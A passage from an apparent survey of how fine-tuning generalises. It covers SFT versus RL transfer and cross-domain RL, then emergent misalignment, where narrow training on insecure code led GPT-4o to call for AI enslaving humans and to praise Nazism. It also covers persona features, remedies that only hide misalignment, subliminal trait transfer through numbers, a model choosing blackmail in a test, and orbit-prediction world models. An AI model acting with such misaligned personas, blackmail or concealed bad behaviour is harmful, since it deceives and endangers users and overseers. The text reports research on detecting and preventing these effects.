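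Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moved the model's representations, but their measurements show that this distance is a poor guide to what a model has lost. They recorded activations for the same questions before and after training, reduced them to the two directions in which they varied most, and measured how far their centre had moved. On mathematics, it moved 19.2 units after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5 after reinforcement learning. On the non-reasoning tasks, where the scores differed most, the distances were nearly equal, at 38.2 and 36.9. A second supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, moved 113.7 units on those tasks but still scored higher than the first, 29.0 against 21.1.

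Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that short training explained much of the weak transfer. They repeated the supervised experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base with 20,480 worked solutions, and after one pass through the data they saw the same result. With more training, scores outside mathematics often fell and then recovered. After eight passes, the model's scores had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on a coding test, from 44.1 to 63.3 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and from 64.2 to 68.9 on following instructions. The model had also become more willing to answer harmful requests.

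Extra training steps alone don't explain the recovery. With the number of steps held equal, eight passes through about 2,500 solutions gave 59.9 percent on the science questions, compared with 46.8 percent for one pass through all 20,480. Model size also mattered, since a model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or nothing from the same data.

Some of the harm that Huan and colleagues measured may also have come from the format of the model's answers. Their supervised model scored 2.3 percent on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test for made-up information. That is far below guessing, so the model was probably not answering in the expected form. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, supervised training raised the same base model's HaluEval score from 54.7 to 72.8.

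The amount of data was unequal too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem uses eight times as many solutions as supervised training with one. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average on twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training did worse with one correct solution per problem, nearly as well with about 39,000 correct solutions, and equally well with 138,000 solutions, including the wrong ones. A mixture of 90 percent solutions from the reinforcement-trained model and 10 percent from a larger model did better still, but a developer has to do the reinforcement learning first to obtain most of that mixture.

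*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for the difference. Reinforcement learning strengthens all of the model's existing approaches that work on the training problems, while supervised training strengthens only the approaches in the examples. How much a model forgets under supervised training then depends on how closely it resembles the model that wrote the examples. When trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model forgot much more than a Qwen model, which even beat its reinforcement-trained counterparts on GPQA-Diamond. The evidence from 2026 thus supports a weaker claim than Huan and colleagues made: reinforcement learning is less likely to damage other abilities, but supervised training can transfer as well with enough suitable data and repetition.

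### Reinforcement learning on other subjects

If training on mathematics improves performance in other subjects, the reverse may also be true. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one subject. The logic problems were about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

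| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on problems about liars improved the model's performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, but training on mathematics did little for its logic or puzzle solving. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was pretrained on much more mathematics than logic or puzzles, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out mathematical ability it already had. They did not test this by varying the pretraining.

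The questions in the science column have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, yet the models started at around 10 percent. After training on mathematics, the score was still only 19.6 percent. Some of that gain may have come from learning to finish with an answer that the scoring program could recognise.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also tests a Qwen3-4B, but format should matter less because the model first went through supervised training on 14 million examples. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised its GPQA-Diamond score from 42.7 to 58.5, more than training on science did (53.8). Training on science raised a mathematics competition score from 56.0 to 64.7, and training on following instructions raised it to 67.8. Training on the four subjects other than tool use barely changed the score on a test of calling software functions, which was 50.1 before and between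 49.6 and 50.6 after, while training on tool use raised it to 59.1.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry between mathematics and conversation. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with a second network scoring the replies, improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Rewarding answers that a program could check brought only limited gains in open-ended conversation, regardless of the prompts used.

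The order of subjects matters when a model trains on one after another. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3 percent on mathematics and 40.8 percent on science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8 and 25.4 percent, so the later training on mathematics had erased much of what it had learned about science.

Researchers disagree about whether training on all the subjects together hurts performance. *To Mix or To Merge* reports little interference, and its mixed model beat the mathematics specialist at mathematics, 81.2 to 77.7, though it trained for more steps in total. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that mixed training consistently fell short of the best specialists, and *One Step, One Lead* (2026) shows clear gaps in mathematics, chat and following instructions.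 Both of these studies included open-ended chat, which *To Mix or To Merge* left out of its reinforcement learning, so chat may be the subject that combines badly with the rest.

The dot product of the gradients isn't enough to tell whether a step will harm a task. In *One Step, One Lead*, the gradients agreed in 9 of 16 trials, but even then a step could do substantial damage to a task. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) gives a possible reason, which is that one number for the whole model can hide both conflict and agreement within its components. The whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering looked almost unrelated, but they consistently conflicted in some components and consistently agreed in others.

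### Why held-out tasks improve

FLAN probably works in large part because it learned to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the dataset in front of each input. On four held-out groups, the version trained on bare inputs averaged 37.3 and the version with names 47.0, against 55.2 for FLAN. The comparison is a little unfair to the version trained on bare inputs, which was first given instructions in the test. Still, the wording should have mattered less if training on many tasks were enough.

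Learning the expected form of an answer also accounts for some of the gains from reinforcement learning. In Hou and colleagues' study, three of the twelve tests accounted for about eight of the ten points gained, and the untrained model had scored poorly on all three. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, supervised training on a stronger model's solutions left the score at 1.1 percent, although guessing would score about 10 percent because questions typically have ten options. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports scores after each stage of training for a model trained to find counterexamples to theorems. Supervised training raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 13 to 55 percent, largely because it learned the answer template. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65 percent.

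Format can't explain all the gains, because *To Mix or To Merge* found large ones even after extensive supervised training. Breadth isn't always necessary either, since training on a single subject can improve several others. When breadth does help, it is probably because a larger mixture is more likely to include whatever a new task needs, as the theory of shared representations predicts. Breadth may also keep a model from treating every prompt as the same kind of exercise.

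The remaining possibility is that tasks share features or ways of working, and Ren and colleagues' experiment with Countdown supports it best. In Countdown, players combine numbers to reach a target. This involves trying a route, checking it and going back, but requires almost no other knowledge. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to the game raised its score from 37.5 to 43.8 percent in coding, from 44.1 to 53.0 in science, and from 77.8 to 91.5 on a mathematics test. Training on short, correct solutions to real mathematics problems raised the mathematics score to only 82.4. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker at reasoning, gained less than one point in mathematics from training on the same game, so learning this procedure seems to help only a model that already has enough knowledge to use it.

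These scores don't show which features the tasks share. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to estimate which features supervised training will change, and predicts from them which subjects will be affected. For reinforcement learning, the estimated features overlapped much less with those that changed. Even a good prediction would show only a correlation. A researcher could test the explanation directly by suppressing the features that training on mathematics had strengthened and checking whether the gains in science disappeared.

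## Unwanted generalisation from narrow fine-tuning

Training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can cause others, just as training it on logic puzzles can improve its mathematics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They first reported this in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as deceiving or harming people.

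### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The training data consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. The requests never mentioned security, and the answers contained no comments or warnings. OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training, but did so in more than 80 percent of held-out tasks afterwards.

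Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. The same training on the newer GPT-4.1 produced misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time.

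Three comparison models help narrow down the cause. The first was fine-tuned on the same requests, but with secure code as the answers, and it did not become broadly misaligned. Therefore, neither fine-tuning in general nor practice at programming can explain the effect.

For the second model, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. This model did not become broadly misaligned either, although it had learned to produce the same code. The effect therefore depends on the request as well as the answer. Betley and colleagues suggest that the deciding factor is the intention the answer implies. Giving someone flawed code is malicious or careless unless they asked for it, in which case it is helpful.

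The third model had learned to comply with harmful requests, but it did not give harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its ability to refuse.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later qualified the second comparison in *Conditional misalignment*. They put the same open-ended questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on the "legitimate" requests gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, while those trained on secure code gave almost none. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3 percent. A legitimate reason in the training data may confine the bad behaviour to similar prompts without preventing it.

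*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. This may describe part of what happens, but the effect also occurs in models that never had such training. Betley and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model trained only to predict text. After fine-tuning, the model answered everything in code, so they had to place the questions inside a programming task. The exact rate of misaligned answers is therefore uncertain, because some answers could count either as insecure code or as misaligned.

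### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspected that training was drawing on a representation the model already had.

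To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Vilars and colleagues applied to tissue images. The list z into which it rewrites each activation vector had 2.1 million entries, and the researchers trained it on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for pretraining text. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, and pass their activations through the same autoencoder.
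2. For each entry i, compute Δᵢ = (average zᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average zᵢ before). Keep the 1,000 entries that stand out most for their increase.
3. Add the direction dᵢ that belongs to an entry to the original model's activations, h′ = h + αdᵢ, and measure how often its answers are misaligned.
4. Subtract the same direction in the fine-tuned models, and see whether misaligned answers become rarer.
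5. Read the passages of text that activate the entry most strongly, and give it a name.

The third and fourth steps test whether an entry affects the answers. The researchers limited α so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

Wang and colleagues identified ten entries that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In chat logs, it responded to prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions by telling the model to play a character. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it suppressed misaligned answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other entries responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

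This suggests how a narrow task could have such broad effects. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including some who would give bad advice. Making such a character more active lowers the error in fine-tuning, because it makes insecure code more likely. The feature that represents the character also influences answers on other subjects, so they change too. Caruana's road network improved at steering in a similar way, by using a feature that another task had helped it to learn.

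*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives a further reason why the behaviour spreads. Models can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict that the behaviour would spread.

### Finding the feature after the harm

Undoing the effect took little training. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, but models retrained this way remained more likely to write insecure code than those retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have reduced the broader misalignment more than the original habit of writing insecure code.

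The toxic persona feature is a reused feature that researchers made partly explicit. A person can read the passages that activate it, name it and adjust its strength. But the name summarises examples, and the individual words that activate the feature often have no obvious connection with that name. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the bad behaviour was and had prompts that produced it.

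The researchers also ranked the entries without those prompts, using only activations on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An investigator could have found them by reading about 100 descriptions, but would then have had to work out which ones could cause harm. The researchers did not test that step.

The feature might still serve as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when just 5 percent of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until bad examples made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code.

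In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four models with public weights. They compared a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes due to the subject. In Gemma 3 27B, raising one feature for harmful characters made 62 percent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. But only a fifth of the features they selected by description could cause misalignment, and the size of the increase Δᵢ did not predict which ones.

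To see where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for passages that activated them, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did, so the question-and-answer form or the style of machine-written text must have mattered as well as the subject matter.

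### How far the persona explains the behaviour

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the models acquire a general evil persona. They took the average vector μ of the training prompts in the original model and measured how far each test prompt's vector h was from it:

distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Prompts that resembled the training data tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned models. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. When Li and colleagues instead told untuned models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers, they found no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness.

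They also found that different datasets change a model in different ways. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28 percent.

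These results are evidence against a single persona taking over in every conversation. They fit better with Wang and colleagues' finding that several features contributed and that different datasets activated different combinations of them. A persona feature could also be most active on prompts similar to the training data, which would make both accounts partly right. Distance is also a limited explanation, because the closer prompts were more open-ended for three of the four datasets, and distance did not reliably predict the effect of adding random tokens to a prompt.

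The training method also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, and 3.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same data instead, the rate was 0.3 percent. They also trained all the weights on bad medical advice while steering the model away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent, although they should have fallen if the direction were the only cause.

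Some of the remedies may have hidden the behaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. Less than 0.4 percent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when the instructions asked for answers in the form of a Python string. When they trained the model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the same instructions was 0.41 percent.

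*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also questions how quickly retraining works. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained much of this. It is unknown whether length contributed to the rapid recovery of OpenAI's models.

### Differences between models and datasets

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports emergent misalignment in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. It can even result from a rank-one LoRA correction, the smallest possible, in which each change to a weight is the product of one number from each of two lists.

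The strength of this generalisation varies greatly, and the reasons are unclear. Betley and colleagues found higher rates of misalignment in stronger models and cite other work in which the rate rose with size in most model families. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight models and 13 datasets. Deception increased fairly consistently, but models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. The study did not repeat the training with different random seeds for every combination, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

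The kind of task seems to matter more than the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained to be bad tutors also misbehaved when tutoring other subjects, much more than models trained to give bad critiques did. A test that covers many subjects but only one kind of request could therefore miss much of the variation.

### Traits transmitted through numbers

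Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment by fine-tuning on number sequences. They told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and fine-tuned another copy on the results with the instruction removed. The second copy gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data. But the sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, so a person reading the data could have noticed something odd.

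In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass between models even when the numbers contain no such clues, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
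3. Take a copy of the same starting model, the student, and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat". The trait can also spread beyond that question. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) mentions students of an owl-loving teacher bringing up owls when they answer everyday questions.

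Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the shared starting weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the geometry for a teacher that acquired its trait through a small change in its weights. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and θ₀ + εu the teacher's, where u is a direction of length one and ε is a small number. If training on the numbers changes the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

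|δ|² − 2ε(δ·u)

For a small enough step, the student moves closer to the teacher whenever δ·u is positive. Suppose each model has two weights, with u = (0.6, 0.8), ε = 0.1 and δ = (0.02, 0.01). Then δ·u = 0.02, and the squared distance between the models changes by 0.0005 − 0.004 = −0.0035, from 0.0100 to 0.0065.

A short calculation shows why δ·u tends to be positive. Let J be a table of how fast each output changes with each weight for a given input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJu. If training reduces the squared difference between them, the student's first step is δ = ηεJᵀJu, where η is the learning rate, and so

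δ·u = ηε|Ju|²

This can't be negative, whatever the input. Learning to imitate the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards all of the teacher's changes, including those that favour cats. The calculation assumes small changes and direct access to the teacher's outputs, but most students learn from sampled text.

The explanation also assumes that a given weight does the same job in both models. This is usually untrue of models trained from different random weights, which is also why averaging two separately trained image classifiers did not produce a working one. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. This suggests that transfer depends on shared starting weights rather than on a readable message about cats in the numbers. A different model should be able to learn from such a message too.

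A teacher that only receives an instruction has the same weights as the student, so this geometry doesn't directly apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction, and that the student's weights change to reproduce the shift. Traits whose direction could not steer the model, such as a love of raccoons, did not transfer.

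### Is a shared starting model necessary?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied how much the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median gain in probability among those students.

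| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing the starting weights is therefore not necessary for transfer, but transfer is much stronger within the same model. Some of the signal must lie in the numbers themselves. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in each sequence with random draws that matched how often the teacher had used each number. These sequences kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo-1B. A statistician could detect that the teacher used some numbers unusually often, but would have no reason to connect this with elephants.

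Subliminal learning can also be fragile. When Nief and colleagues kept Qwen's default instructions, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9 percent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

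Skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A control student stayed at the original model's accuracy of 26.6 percent.

Inspecting a student model's weights may reveal a trait that can't be found by reading its training data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a new method to identify the transmitted trait from the weights of nearly every student they tested.

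Developers who train one model on another's answers can't rely on filtering out the bad ones. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to choose blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both largely to the model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but dropping the prompts from the training data did not. Subliminal learning is one of several possible explanations, and they have not yet found which properties of the data transmit the behaviour.

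## Physics models: planetary orbits and cosmology

Physicists already represent planetary motion and the clumping of matter in the universe explicitly, with a short list of named quantities and the equations that connect them. They can therefore check whether a pretrained network uses the same quantities when it learns a new task.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force,

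F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both accounts predict orbits well, but Newton's also applies to tides, cannonballs and spacecraft. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns anything like Newton's law.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, ignoring the planets' tiny pull on one another. Each system became a sequence of positions, recorded every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems not used in training, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the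 planet stays where it is.

### The inductive bias probe

We can't tell from these scores which description of a solar system the network will use for a new task, and an ordinary probe may be able to decode several descriptions from the same vector.

Vafa and colleagues therefore studied how the model learns. A learner with only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias determines which guesses it makes. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a planet and its sun consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. If the transformer had learned to think of orbits in these terms, it should give similar answers for similar states, whatever new quantity it is learning to predict. The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

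1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, the answer is a different weighted sum of the quantities in the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset.
3. Have all 100 copies make predictions for the same held-out inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how far apart the predictions are, averaged over the copies.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare the results.

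Suppose inputs A and B have nearly the same state. After training on three of the datasets, the oracle might predict 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4 for A, and 0.2, 0.8 and −0.4 for B. The average squared gap is 0.01/3, or about 0.003. If the transformer's copies predict the same values as the oracle for A but 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5 for B, the gap is (0.25 + 0.64 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.57. The transformer's predictions for A and B are then very different, although the two inputs are almost the same under Newton's mechanics.

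The probe measures only whether the transformer groups inputs as the oracle does. It doesn't score the predictions for accuracy, because 100 examples are usually compatible with more than one rule. On the orbits, the transformer's groupings matched the oracle's poorly. Its copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

The same method works for simpler worlds, such as one where a walker moves along a line of five positions and the network reads a list of moves (left, right or stay). From position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that tracks the position should treat the two lists alike. Vafa and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained to predict the next move always ranked a legal move highest, but it scored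 0.483, compared with 0.268 for one with random starting weights.

In the board game Othello, the researchers found a likely reason for such scores. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and a network can mostly predict moves without distinguishing these boards. The networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still drew a board with the correct set of legal moves. In Meng and colleagues' terms, the networks had kept the distinctions needed for the source task and neglected others.

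Pretraining still raised the Othello transformer's accuracy at predicting whether black or white has more pieces from 75.4 to 95.6 percent. Yet according to the probe, the pretrained transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike than one with random weights (0.703 compared with 0.708), and was worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 compared with 0.843). The disagreement may arise because the probe labels boards at random, while counting pieces follows a simple rule. Across the five kinds of network tested, those with better probe results tended to transfer better, but five is a small sample. A poor probe result is therefore evidence that a network has not organised its inputs by the true state, but the network may still have learned something reusable.

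### Force predictions and symbolic regression

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force that Newton's law describes, here acting on the planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions were poor. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that knew the state.

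They then fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression to search many possible formulas for one that described its predictions. The formulas were built from addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they called galaxies.

| Predictions | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
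|---|---|
| Transformer, galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Transformer, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Transformer, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Oracle, all five galaxies | m₁m₂/r² |

None of the transformer's formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three don't contain the distance at all. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that it behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas may also differ because no short formula fits the predictions, in which case the search could return almost any formula. Either way, the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

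One possible objection is that the transformer could not have known the planets' masses. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its own mass, so

a = (G × M × m/r²)/m = GM/r²

where M is the mass of the sun and m that of the planet. Because m cancels, a light and a heavy planet follow the same orbit, and positions alone can't reveal which one is heavier. The force does depend on m, and the oracle received it.

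The researchers partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay constant within a system, so only the dependence on distance remained to be learned. They also pretrained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and their positions do reveal the masses. This transformer also did badly on an easier version of the probe, with two labelled points from each orbit. Symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/exp(r), which falls with distance, but exponentially rather than as 1/r², and leaves out one of the masses.

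In a small additional test, they gave three mid-2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems and the force at a few points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

### Three assumptions about space and time

In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued that the transformer had failed because its design lacked some simple assumptions about space and time. They added three such assumptions in experiments with simulated planets that orbit a fixed sun.

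Liu and colleagues began with the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so a transformer has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. They examined the vectors in the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Points from different parts of a circular orbit fell into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argued that without accurate positions, the network can't compute distances and therefore can't compute forces. They acknowledged that the network may store positions in a form that a linear probe misses, which seems likely to some extent, since the network predicted positions very accurately.

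To see what helps, they trained small transformers on sine waves and fitted

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Fewer bins give a better map but coarser predictions. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes nearby points similar from the start.

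Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced this difference to accumulating errors. When a network predicts a whole orbit, it uses each prediction as an input for the next, so a small mistake can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this growth because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than those that used bins at every training set size tested.

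These two changes improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues restricted how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, acceleration is approximately the change in velocity divided by Δt, which gives

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a × Δt²

Two positions and a rule for the acceleration a are therefore enough to continue an orbit. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. The acceleration is (−1, 0), toward the sun, so the next position is about (2 − 0.9801 − 0.04, 0.1987) = (0.9799, 0.1987). The exact position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

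Liu and colleagues trained some networks that could use the last 2 positions and others that could use the last 100. They then used linear probes to look for the force and the ellipse's measurements, such as its length, width and orientation. The table gives approximate R² values from the best layer.

| Positions the network could use | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
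| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

When given a short history of past positions, the network represented the force almost exactly, as a Newtonian calculation requires. It represented the ellipse almost exactly when the history was long, as if it fitted a curve to the past positions and continued it. Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results.

The restricted network still had enough information to work out the ellipse. In these simulations GM was always 1, so a planet's position and velocity determine its whole orbit, and two positions give both approximately. A network with 100 positions could likewise have computed the force from the latest one. The length of the history influenced which quantities the networks came to represent, even though both had the information for either method.

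### Does the reply answer the criticism?

The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent a gravitational force without anyone programming the law into it. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2023, in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but that network had Newton's laws of motion built in.

The work by Liu and colleagues does not show that the original transformer had understood more than Vafa and colleagues thought. In an interview for MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explained that his team was asking only whether models had moved from predictions to a deeper account of the world, not whether they could. The two groups largely agree on that question. Liu and colleagues write that prediction is necessary but not sufficient. Their results support this, because the network that represented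 the force predicted less accurately than the one that represented the ellipse, so choosing between them by prediction error would have meant keeping the wrong one for studying forces.

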